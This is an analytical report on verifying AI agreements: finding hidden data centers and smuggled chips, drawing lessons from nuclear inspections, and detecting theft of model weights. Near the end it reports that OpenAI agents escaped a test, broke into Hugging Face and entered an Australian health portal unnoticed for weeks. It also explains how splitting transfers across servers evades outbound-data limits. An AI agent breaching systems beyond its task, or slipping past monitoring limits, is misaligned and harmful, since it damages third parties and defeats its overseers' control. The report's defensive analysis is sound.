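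Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one test of this reasoning, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites the sample contained, and a perfect score proves little if there were only a few. At a 95 percent confidence limit, a program that found ten out of ten could still have a true success rate as low as 74 percent. Finding thirty out of thirty would raise that limit to 90 percent, and a hundred out of a hundred would raise it to 97 percent. The four misses are also weak evidence, since a program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

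The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program could begin to fail anywhere in that range. The test and the cooling equipment both make it reasonable to treat 10 megawatts as a size at which satellites usually find a data center, but neither shows that they would miss a 6-megawatt site.

Satellites' detection limit is measured in electrical power, but the authorities care about computing capacity. At Omaha, each H100-equivalent now uses about 1,200 watts. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, or about 440 watts each. At that efficiency, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 8,400. If satellites don't improve, sites too small for them to find reliably will be able to hold more computing capacity.

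### Why small sites cause more false alarms

About 3 percent of US commercial buildings have central chillers and 43 percent have packaged air conditioners, according to the government survey that Koopmanschap and Barten use. In a country with the same proportions and a million commercial buildings, ten of which hide 1,000 H100s each, a search for chillers would produce about 30,000 candidates, or 3,000 for every real site. The 60 inspection teams in the earlier example, which make 2,700 visits a year, would need 11 years to see them all. If the ten sites had only 100 H100s each, a search for air conditioners would produce 430,000 candidates, which would take the teams about 160 years to visit.

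A 10-megawatt data center has far more cooling than most buildings its size. If an office needs about 100 watts of cooling per square meter, 10 megawatts would be enough for 100,000 square meters of offices, while 10,000 H100s, which need roughly that much cooling, fit into about 2,000. Looking for cooling towers alone wouldn't shorten the list of candidates much, because they are common on very large buildings and 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters also have one. But if only one in a thousand of the smaller buildings with towers had that much cooling for its size, about 30 candidates would remain, and a single team could visit them within a year.

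One megawatt of cooling, by the same rule, would suit an office building of 10,000 square meters, which nobody would find odd.

Searching a whole country is also harder than judging a picture of one building. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, partly because recent sharp images are hard to obtain. These start at about $15 per square kilometer, so covering Malaysia's roughly 330,000 square kilometers once would cost at least $5 million. Free images with 10-meter pixels show large construction sites, so an agency could use those first and buy sharp images only of places where the ground has changed.

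Epoch AI has located 15 percent of AI computing power, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that its researchers looked only for large sites, so the figure doesn't measure how often satellite searches succeed. A fairer test would give analysts a region where the examiners know the data centers and the analysts don't, then count both the sites the analysts miss and the ordinary buildings they flag.

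### Power records and the people who hold them

An office building uses much less electricity at night than in the afternoon, while a cluster training a model runs around the clock. An electricity company can therefore search its meter readings for customers with a high, flat load, remove the ones it can explain, and compare the rest with the list of declared data centers.

The list of sites that draw at least 10 megawatts is short enough to be manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, which is probably too low because company-owned and Chinese sites are missing. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts, and inspectors may have to look inside to tell a mine from an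 AI data center. Lowering the threshold to 1 megawatt adds hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. At 100 kilowatts, there are millions of similar customers in the United States alone.

Electricity records can also show how much training a site could have done. For example, a training run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes roughly 7 million kilowatt-hours, or ten megawatts for 29 days. Wasil and colleagues warn that such conversions are coarse and may reveal only large violations.

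Investigators can use satellites without anyone's permission, but they need access to a country's airspace to fly surveillance aircraft and the electricity company's records to analyze power use. A government can order a domestic electricity company to hand over its records, but abroad it depends on the host government, which may itself be hiding the site. Spies might obtain grid data without consent, but investigators can't rely on that.

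A data center that generates its own power leaves no revealing record of its electricity use with the utility. However, its generators take up space and give off heat, and they can be counted from overhead. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 by April 2025. The company began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints.

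Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power records with images because the two are independent. They are only partly independent, since a large hospital has both big chillers and a load that continues through the night. If 2 percent of the 30,000 buildings with chillers also had a flat load, 600 candidates would remain, or 6,000 if the share were 20 percent.

### Warning during construction

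Large data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, and for much of that time the work is in plain view. The Federation of American Scientists followed one at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, which Khazna, the developer, planned as a 100-megawatt site:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Images show two fenced construction yards and some white storage units |
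| October 14, 2024 | Images show the outline of the site and disturbed ground |
| October 15, 2024 | Khazna announces the project and promises operation by the third quarter of 2025 |
| April 3, 2025 | Images show unfinished foundations |
| April 21, 2025 | Khazna reports that the steel structures are complete and gives December 2026 for the first phase |
| August 22, 2025 | Images show the steel frame nearing completion |

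The first image was taken more than five months before the announcement and about two and a half years before the planned completion. But nobody could have identified a data center from two fenced yards next to a housing development. The analyst already knew what would be built there when looking back through the archive, so the five-month lead is the most warning that a searcher could have had.

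Analysts are likely to recognize a data center long after construction begins, because builders install cooling equipment and substations after the roof and walls. If the cooling equipment for 10,000 chips appears six months before opening and an analyst spots it at once, there are about 180 days before the chips start work. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP takes another 29 days. Authorities that need 60 days to respond would have 149 days to spare. If the analyst spots the site on opening day instead, the training run will finish 31 days before the response takes effect.

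Electricity companies may know about a data center even earlier. In July 2024, the utility in Memphis published a map showing a planned 150-megawatt substation for Colossus, ten months before it confirmed that xAI was receiving that much power. Officials who want early warning should ask utilities for records of new connection requests as well as meter readings.

Once a site is running, ordinary satellite images become less useful because little changes outside. Cars in the parking lot show that staff are present but not what they are doing. Heat images and power records are more useful at this stage. Operators may put smaller data centers in existing buildings, which avoids the visible construction that would otherwise give months of warning.

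### Deliberate concealment

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined an extreme case, a hidden training cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They think a state could power and cool it, but repairs would be a severe obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many common faults in such clusters require a person to replug or clean a part.

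A finished underwater site would be hard to detect by heat or sound, but its construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables that such a site needs. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings more likely choices. These may be easier to find than underwater sites once they are running, but their construction attracts less attention.

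Investigators can use sensors to detect vibration from cooling equipment at underground sites. The sensors have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are not practical for searching a whole country. Investigators may first need a tip from a whistleblower or spy.

Concealment also makes a data center slower and more expensive to build. A state may accept that, but a company that wants to rent out chips at a profit probably won't. The pessimistic ratings for hidden sites therefore matter most for sites built by governments. Koopmanschap and Barten describe this part of their analysis as very uncertain.

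### Training spread over many sites

A developer can also divide a large cluster among smaller buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, gives the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each. Together they have 100,000 chips, but each draws only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Clymer's test has no data for sites in that power range.

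The sites would have to exchange results over longer and slower connections. Google has already trained a model across several data centers, and Scher and Thiergart expect this to become practical for more developers. They think a government determined to break an agreement would pay for such training even if it cost 30 percent more than training in one place.

However, splitting a cluster gives searchers more chances to find part of it. If each of the 20 sites had an independent 10 percent chance of discovery, searchers would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. In practice the chances are related, because a disguise that works at one site will probably work at the others. Finding one site also leaves 95 percent of the chips running, unless investigators can follow its deliveries, staff or data connections to the rest.

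Analysts shouldn't judge each building separately. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* counts neighboring buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center, using 10 kilometers as a rule of thumb for the maximum distance between them. That is sensible for a public directory, but it would list 20 cooperating sites in different provinces as 20 separate medium-sized data centers.

Some restrictions would require finding even smaller data centers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centers are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. Satellites would therefore be of little use for enforcing a ban on this research.

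### Tracking chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should concentrate on tracking chips, partly because small data centers are hard to find. They give two other reasons. First, chips are closer to what an agreement would restrict, since more than 80 percent of data center power in 2024 went to computing other than AI. If a rule covered all large data centers, inspectors would have to enter many buildings without AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Second, the chip supply chain is narrow, so an authority would have to watch fewer than 20 factories.

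These are good reasons to start with chips, but tracking them from the factory doesn't help find chips that have already disappeared. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were in China by the end of 2025, enough to fill 66 sites with 10,000 each. A registry can show that chips are missing and provide an upper bound on hidden capacity, but somebody has to find the building before inspectors can enter it or authorities can cut off its power.

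Scher and Thiergart accept this and recommend monitoring both data centers and chips, with the emphasis on chips. They think monitoring data centers alone may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies are less likely to build secret sites and the government can demand records, but that it would not be enough between rival states.

The two methods also make each other easier. If a registry shows that a distributor in one province can't account for 2,000 chips, analysts can look for a 2-megawatt load in that province instead of searching the whole country. If a utility reports a customer whose 10-megawatt load nobody can explain, inspectors can compare the serial numbers of the chips on site with the list of missing chips.

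## Political signs, insiders and intelligence sources

People with inside knowledge can reveal sites too small for satellites to find. For example, an electrician who wired a hidden data center knows where it is, even if the owner has disguised the cooling equipment. Political signs can help analysts decide which countries and companies to watch. Both kinds of evidence also produce false alarms, and a false alarm about Iraq helped start a war in 2003.

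### Signs of motive and signs of an act

A sign of motive is evidence that somebody is more likely to try to divert chips, while a sign of an act is a trace of something the diverter has already done. Several political observations fall between the two.

| Observation | Sign of | When it appears | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National goal to lead in AI | Motive | Years before | Most large countries have one |
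| Budget for more data centers than lawful chips could fill | Motive | Months or years before | Plan relies on domestic chips, or nobody carries it out |
| State order for restricted chips | Preparation | Before delivery | Buyer expects a license |
| Weak enforcement in a transit country | Opportunity | Before and during | Too few inspectors, or no law against re-export |
| Refusal of an inspection | Possible act | After delivery | Sovereignty, trade secrets |
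| Researchers stop publishing or change employers | Possible act | Months after work begins | Commercial secrecy, better pay |
| Model that needs more chips than its maker is known to have | Possible act | After training | Rented chips, better methods, exaggeration |

A government's goals can be a poor guide to what companies will do. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has cautioned Chinese firms against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and has tied some import approvals to purchases of domestic chips. This may not reduce demand for smuggled Nvidia chips, because firms that are short of computing power still want them, and some may now have a reason to evade both the Chinese and US governments.

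Changes in US policy are more useful for predicting when smuggling might increase. Tang and Tran expect that if cloud access tightens, some firms could buy hardware instead, which might add to smuggling. Barred customers who expect to lose their rented chips when the US grace period ends in February 2027 therefore have a motive to find other chips first. Sellers could check new distributors more carefully until then.

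Weak enforcement by a transit country makes diversion more likely. It also makes diversion harder to notice, because officials who never open crates produce no records of what was in them. Since these effects are separate, an analyst can count weak enforcement both in estimating how likely diversion is and in estimating how hard it is to notice, without repeating the error in the dispute over reprocessing in Japan.

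A government's refusal of all foreign inspections is little evidence about any particular site. But if it admits inspectors to nine data centers and refuses the tenth, where imports exceed the declared chips, the refusal is a good reason to suspect that site. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, a host government that blocks an end-use check for 60 days exposes the company concerned to extra paperwork on future purchases. After another 60 days, BIS starts the process of blacklisting the company. These 120 days are the whole period that the suggested standard allows for discovering 1,600 chips.

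A false explanation can be stronger evidence than a refusal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes Syria's purchases of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria told the IAEA the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but according to the shipping documents, it was for filtering acid. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged to have been a secret reactor.

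A sudden stop in publishing can also point to a secret program. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Silence is weaker evidence in AI because companies routinely keep their methods secret from competitors. It would be more suspicious if a dozen specialists in large training runs all moved to an institute with no known data center.

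Tracking such moves may be feasible. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Their draft treaty would let the United States and China interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in high-risk organizations. About 23 interviewers, each doing two interviews a day for 220 days a year, could see all 5,000 people twice a year. These measures are meant to enforce a ban on research, though, and most chip smugglers are not researchers.

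### Models that need more chips than their makers are known to have

Analysts can estimate how much computing a language model required if its developer publishes two numbers, the weights the model uses for each piece of text and the number of pieces (tokens) in its training data:

*training FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens*

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek said the main training run took 54 days, or about 2.66 million chip-hours, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia could lawfully sell in China until October 2023. Each chip would have had to average about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly 35 percent of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers. That rate is plausible, so the published figures are consistent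 with one another.

If the model had required ten times as much computing in the same 54 days, DeepSeek would have needed about 20,000 such chips, and an analyst could have asked where the other 18,000 were. They might have been smuggled, but the developer might instead have rented chips abroad, found a more efficient method or exaggerated.

A developer whose claim is consistent may still have diverted chips. DeepSeek's figures left out its earlier experiments, so they don't show how many other chips it had. Developers also usually publish such figures after training has finished, which is too late to stop the training run.

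### How the IAEA evaluates a country

The IAEA handles ambiguous evidence by comparing different kinds of information about the same country. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three streams:

- *Declarations:* what the country reports, whether it has to or not.
- *Inspection results:* what the agency collects itself, mostly on site.
- *Other information:* open sources, the agency's databases and what governments volunteer about other countries.

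Analysts look for contradictions among the three. Baker points out that even false declarations help, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. The same method would work for chips. Suppose a country declares 40,000 AI chips at six sites and inspectors find all 40,000, but foreign customs records show exports of 52,000 chips to that country and a local newspaper mentions a seventh data center. The extra 12,000 chips could be in a warehouse, and the newspaper could be wrong, but inspectors now know to ask about the seventh site.

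Under the IAEA's strongest agreements, called Additional Protocols, inspectors can ask to visit almost any location and can wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The agency can report a country to the UN Security Council if it cannot verify compliance, without having to prove that the country diverted anything. In practice, it seems to report only serious cases.

The process is slow by the standards of chip diversion. The IAEA draws its conclusions about once a year, so a diversion that begins on a random day has only a one-in-three chance of an evaluation within the next 120 days. That evaluation may also be inconclusive. Baker notes that for 2021 the agency was still evaluating whether there were undeclared materials or activities in 60 of the 132 countries with an Additional Protocol and a full safeguards agreement in force. The share was similar before the pandemic.

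### A shared open-source database

Krawec examined 24 IAEA tools and considers the agency's Open Source Information System one of the best candidates for use in AI. The system searches the web for a list of keywords and collects news reports, government publications, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts. It updates twice a day and tags each item by country, facility and stage of nuclear fuel production. Software predicts how relevant each item is, and an analyst responsible for that country then confirms or discards it and corrects the tags. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day on this, depending on their other duties.

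An AI version would collect model announcements, research papers, patents, corporate filings and hardware shipping information, and tag each item with the country, company, model and chips involved. Krawec rates its feasibility as high because independent researchers could build it from public information without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by AI companies as medium and mandatory hardware inventories, which would require an authority with the power to demand them, as low.

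The high rating is for building the database, and nobody has yet tested how many diversions it would reveal. Its main benefit would probably be to connect facts that different people already have. For example, a customs researcher may know that a distributor received 2,000 chips, while a local reporter knows that the distributor's data center never opened.

Krawec accepts that coverage would be incomplete. Ten articles that repeat one anonymous claim are also only one piece of evidence, so each entry should name the original source. A public database would let smugglers check whether anyone had noticed them. The IAEA keeps its system internal, and an AI version could publish general information but send leads on possible crimes to investigators first.

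### Whistleblowers and interviews

Scher and colleagues rate methods of finding chips by cluster size. For international verification, they consider satellites very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more and of no use for 100 or fewer, while they consider whistleblowers very useful at every size down to 16. They rate whistleblowers lower for a government searching its own territory, where it can demand sales records and question technicians. Sting operations, in which officers pose as buyers or sellers, could help at home but would raise sovereignty problems abroad. All these ratings are their own judgments and don't come from measured results.

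The chance of a report depends on how many people know. If each insider has the same independent chance *p* of reporting within a year, then for *n* insiders and a period of *t* years:

*chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)*

| People who know | Chance within 120 days if p = 1% | Chance within 120 days if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 16% |
| 50 | 15% | 57% |
| 200 | 48% | 97% |

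A small ring of smugglers can therefore keep a secret much more easily than the staff of a large data center can. Setting up thousands of dummy servers, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, takes many people. The formula overstates the chance of a leak from groups whose leaders choose people for their loyalty, because the same loyalty or fear may keep all of them silent.

Protecting and rewarding people who report can increase *p*, but current US laws cover chip smuggling only in part. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from retaliating against staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't protect a warehouse worker who reports missing servers. The US Treasury pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases of money laundering or sanctions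 violations, which sometimes overlap with smuggling. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, as introduced in the Senate in 2025, would create a similar program at BIS for export violations.

A share of a future fine may not persuade someone to report diversion if they could lose their job next week, and an employee in China may risk prison. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments offer asylum as well as money. Rewards will also attract mistaken tips and malicious ones from competitors, so an agency should first follow up the tips it can check quickly, such as those with serial numbers or photographs.

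Interviews reach people who would not come forward on their own. Cooling technicians, hardware vendors and data center staff may not know that a project is illegal, and so may have no reason to lie about where they worked. An inspector can ask several of them separately how many servers they installed and compare their answers with the declaration.

### What intelligence agencies add

Spies and intercepted messages can reveal a plan before any chips move. In nuclear cases, agencies have also watched the trade in specialized equipment. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities diverted the cargo ship *BBC China*, which was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons program two months later.

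The IAEA depends heavily on intelligence agencies to find secret sites. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. It began investigating in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely because of intelligence tips. In Iraq, it had special powers from the Security Council after the Gulf War. The IAEA's routine procedures did not start any of the four investigations, although almost all involved countries without an Additional Protocol in force.

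No nuclear treaty requires intelligence agencies to share what they know. They may withhold a tip to protect a source, and other governments may suspect them of inventing the tips they do share. An inspection can confirm a secret tip with evidence that others accept. BIS could ask a chip seller to hold a delivery because of an intercepted message, but it would need evidence it can show publicly to persuade a foreign government to close a data center.

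### Four tests from the nuclear record

The starting dates in this table are approximate, because governments do not announce secret programs.

| Case | Start | Discovery | Delay | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Secret enrichment work, about 1982 | Mid-1991 | About 9 years | Inspections after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War |
| Iran's Natanz plant | Construction, about 2000 | By August 2002 | About 2 years | Intelligence agencies; an exile group announced it publicly |
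| Syria's reactor | Construction, about 2001 | Early 2007 | About 6 years | Photographs from inside, which Israeli intelligence obtained |
| Iraq in 2003 | No active program | None | None | Inspections cast doubt on the claims; a search after the invasion disproved them |

Before 1991, Iraq ran part of its nuclear program in buildings next to ones that the IAEA was inspecting. According to Baker, the countries that designed the inspections in the 1970s had assumed that intelligence agencies would discover secret facilities and report them. The agencies missed how far Iraq's program had advanced, and inspectors had no mandate to check the neighboring buildings. This failure led to the Additional Protocols, and it shows that two layers of detection are of little use if each relies on the other to cover the same gap.

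Many accounts credit the exile group with discovering the Natanz plant, but Baker finds compelling the argument that US intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA. If so, dating the discovery from the group's press conference overstates how long detection took. Dating a smuggling case from the unsealing of an indictment causes the same error.

The nuclear sites in Iran and Syria were discovered years after construction began, but before either had produced material for a weapon. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor about six months after obtaining the photographs. Similarly, the United States accused Russia of breaking a 1987 missile treaty about five years after Russia began developing the banned weapon, but tests went on for another two years. Nuclear and missile programs take so long that even slow intelligence can be timely. By contrast, the earlier example of 10,000 smuggled chips took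 119 days in all, with 90 days for shipping and installation and 29 days for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The shortest delay in the table, two years, is about six times that long.

The false alarm over Iraq began with real signs of motive. Saddam Hussein had tried to build a bomb before, and he had kept inspectors out since 1998. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that he had restarted the program. Much of their evidence that he had done so was ambiguous or false. Most of the agencies thought that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges, but the tubes were for rockets. Documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries, as the IAEA told the Security Council on March 7, 2003. The invasion began less than two weeks later, and the search that followed found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

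The agencies had underestimated Iraq before 1991, which probably made them less willing to accept innocent explanations in 2002. An analyst can guard against this by asking how strong the same evidence would look against a country with no motive. The tubes would then have looked like an ordinary military purchase. How strong the evidence must be also depends on the response. A suspicion too weak to justify an attack can justify delaying a server shipment for a month, because a seller who turns out to be wrong can apologize and deliver it.

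### Where the comparison with AI fails

Baker is cautiously optimistic about applying nuclear methods to AI, partly because the strongest nuclear inspection systems have no known major failures. But these systems have faced few tests. Iran is the only country known to have pursued nuclear weapons while applying an Additional Protocol, and inspectors there found traces of undeclared activity.

Baker also identifies differences that make AI harder to verify. Enrichment scatters tiny particles that inspectors can collect, but a chip leaves no such trace in a room once someone removes it. Inspectors may also have to establish what a chip was computing, which has no close nuclear equivalent. Governments accepted nuclear inspections after the dangers had become obvious, whereas some of the risks of AI are still speculative. However, far fewer companies make advanced chips than handle uranium, which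 makes verification easier.

Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to inspections, so refusing one can violate an international obligation. But China never agreed to enforce US export controls, and a Chinese company that refuses a US inspector may simply be obeying its own government.

The nuclear record may also be more complete than the record of chip smuggling. Baker argues that few successful weapons programs have stayed secret, since a country usually wants others to know it has the bomb. A company with smuggled chips has no such reason to reveal them, and can publicize the model it trained without saying where the chips came from.

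## Detecting the theft and use of model weights

Model weights can be stolen without going missing from an inventory, so the owner has to watch for signs that somebody is preparing a theft, copying the file or running the stolen model. Early signs are the most useful because copying may take only hours, but they are also the easiest to explain as innocent activity.

| Stage | Sign | Who can notice | Innocent explanation |
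|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Requests for access that a job doesn't require | Security team | New project |
| Preparation | Undisclosed second job, or an offer from a rival | Colleagues, managers, business contacts | Ordinary job search |
| Preparation | Login from a place where the employee shouldn't be | Security team | Unreported travel |
| Copying | Heavy reading of weight files or backups | Security team, cloud provider | Move to new servers |
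| Copying | New device or account receives large files | Security team | Replacement laptop |
| Copying | Unusual outgoing traffic | Security team, cloud provider | New customer, scheduled backup |
| Use | Rival's service answers like the owner's model | Owner, customers, researchers | Distillation, similar training data |

Few thefts would produce all of these signs. An outside intruder has no second job to hide, and an employee who already works with the weights doesn't need new access.

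### What Google noticed about Linwei Ding

One insider case is unusually well documented, although it involved trade secrets rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, took confidential documents about the company's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. The dates in the table come mainly from the original indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024).

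| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account |
| About June 2022 | A Chinese start-up offers him the post of chief technology officer |
| October 29, 2022 | He travels to China for five months and meets investors there |
| May 2, 2023 | The first series of uploads ends, with more than 500 files taken |
| By May 30, 2023 | He founds his own AI company in Shanghai |
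| December 2, 2023 | He uploads more files to a second personal account |
| December 8, 2023 | Google, having noticed the December uploads, questions him |
| December 29, 2023 | Google discovers the first series |

Google found the first series of uploads 587 days after it began and 241 days after it ended, but noticed the December uploads within six days. The company logged file transfers to outside storage services, and software and analysts reviewed access records for signs of misuse. Prosecutors say that Ding converted the documents to another format before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

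On December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of another company. This evidence, which came from outside the network, led Google to lock his laptop, search his network history and find the earlier uploads. The FBI carried out its first search on January 6, the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Google could have searched the full history on December 8, when Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything. That would have shortened the delay by only 21 days, but those days mattered. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the Justice Department said Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he left the company, so he did it after the interview. A security team that finds one small violation should therefore examine everything the account has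 done.

It can only do so if the logs still exist. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, warns that the standard 90-day log retention period is too short for long intrusions. With 90 days of logs, Google's investigators could have looked back only to September 30, 2023, almost five months after the first series ended.

Google also compared building entries with network logins, and a login from the wrong place would trigger an alert. While Ding was in China, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office, so the entry records showed Ding in California. The comparison could reveal his absence only if he logged in from abroad. Google discovered the borrowed badge by watching camera footage, also on December 29.

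A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts each of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August, the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1 he received a sentence of one day less than a year. He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

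Weights are easier to guard than the know-how Ding took. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the US research organization RAND, points out that such know-how is spread over code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that some of it can leave in a short conversation. The 2,000 pages that prosecutors presented at Ding's trial might take up a few megabytes. A large model's weights take up about a hundred thousand times as much, so a system that measures outgoing data is much more likely to detect their theft.

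### How long other intruders went unnoticed

Intruders in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 9 days when the victim discovered the intrusion and 25 when an outsider reported it, according to longform.social. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and so resemble the insiders an AI laboratory has to worry about. Some intruders who hid on network equipment stayed for almost 400 days.

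The espionage figure is the most relevant to weights, because a state that wants a leading model would probably use its intelligence service. Half of those intrusions lasted longer than 122 days, and the statistics leave out undiscovered intrusions. But Mandiant counts from the intruder's first entry, and a thief may spend weeks finding the weights before copying them, which would give the owner time to act.

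Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, neither of them a theft of weights, show how long a leading laboratory can take to learn what its own systems are doing. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the agents were apparently active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

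The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found signs of an attack on one of its internal systems on July 19 and linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day. OpenAI therefore took nine days to recognize an attack by its own agents, and Hugging Face noticed it first.

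The second delay was longer. An OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, on June 18. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI found the activity about 58 days later, in mid-August, while reviewing old records because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian agency on September 10 by emailing a public inbox. The agency first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, 96 days after the entry. More than a third of that time passed after OpenAI had found the activity. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's own systems also missed the intrusion and that an official investigation will examine why.

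An agent looking up statistics sends far less data than somebody copying a large model, so OpenAI might notice a theft of weights sooner. But the incidents are a reason not to assume that a well-funded laboratory checks every unexpected outgoing connection within hours.

Two well-known leaks of model weights provide little evidence about detection delays, because the leakers published the files, whereas a thief who wants an advantage over competitors would keep them private. In early March 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Within days Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model. Both models had already left their developers'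 systems lawfully, so the developers' internal logs could not have recorded the leaks.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading laboratory's weights in 2026. That is weak evidence that none took place, since an owner may not know of a theft or prefer not to announce it.

### Access logs and two-person approval

An access log records which account opened a file, when and from which device it did so, and how much it read. The security team can then look for activity that is unusual for an account, such as when an engineer who normally reads test results opens every part of a model one night.

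As with red flags for chip buyers, most alarms will be false. Suppose 2,000 employees have accounts on the relevant systems, and software wrongly flags one account in a thousand each day. The security team then gets two false alarms a day, or 3,650 in five years. If one real theft occurs in that time, analysts who have dismissed thousands of false alarms may dismiss the genuine one too. The team can reduce the number of alarms by requiring a second sign, such as outgoing traffic or a new device, before waking anyone at night.

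Under two-person approval, an employee who wants to open the weights must state a reason, and a second employee must agree before the system grants access. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* lists this among more than 100 security controls that the company introduced when it released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. If one in 100 employees were willing to steal, and the system chose the second person at random, both would be willing in only one case in 10,000.

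The protection is weaker if the thief can choose the second person, or if that person approves dozens of requests a day without reading them. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge was an intern, according to NDTV Profit, and may not have known what the favor was for. Even so, each request leaves a record with two names and a reason that an investigator can check later.

Two-person approval does little against an intruder who has taken over a server that answers customers' questions, because that server must already hold the whole model in memory. The owner's remaining chance is to notice the weights leaving the server.

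### How a low outbound limit buys time

A limit on outgoing data slows a thief much more than it slows employees, who mostly need small amounts of data from the systems that hold the weights. The owner can use the extra time only if unusual traffic also raises an alarm. Anthropic calls its own limits preliminary and expects to eventually lower them so far that stealing weights before anyone notices becomes very difficult, even for an attacker who has deeply penetrated its systems.

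To keep a one-terabyte file from leaving within Mandiant's figure of 14 days, the owner has to hold a thief's total transfer speed below about 6.6 megabits per second. For Mandiant's figure of 122 days, the limit is about 0.76 megabits per second, less than one video call needs.

The limit has to apply to the whole system. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server were limited to one megabit per second, each could still send its 100-megabyte share in about 13 minutes.

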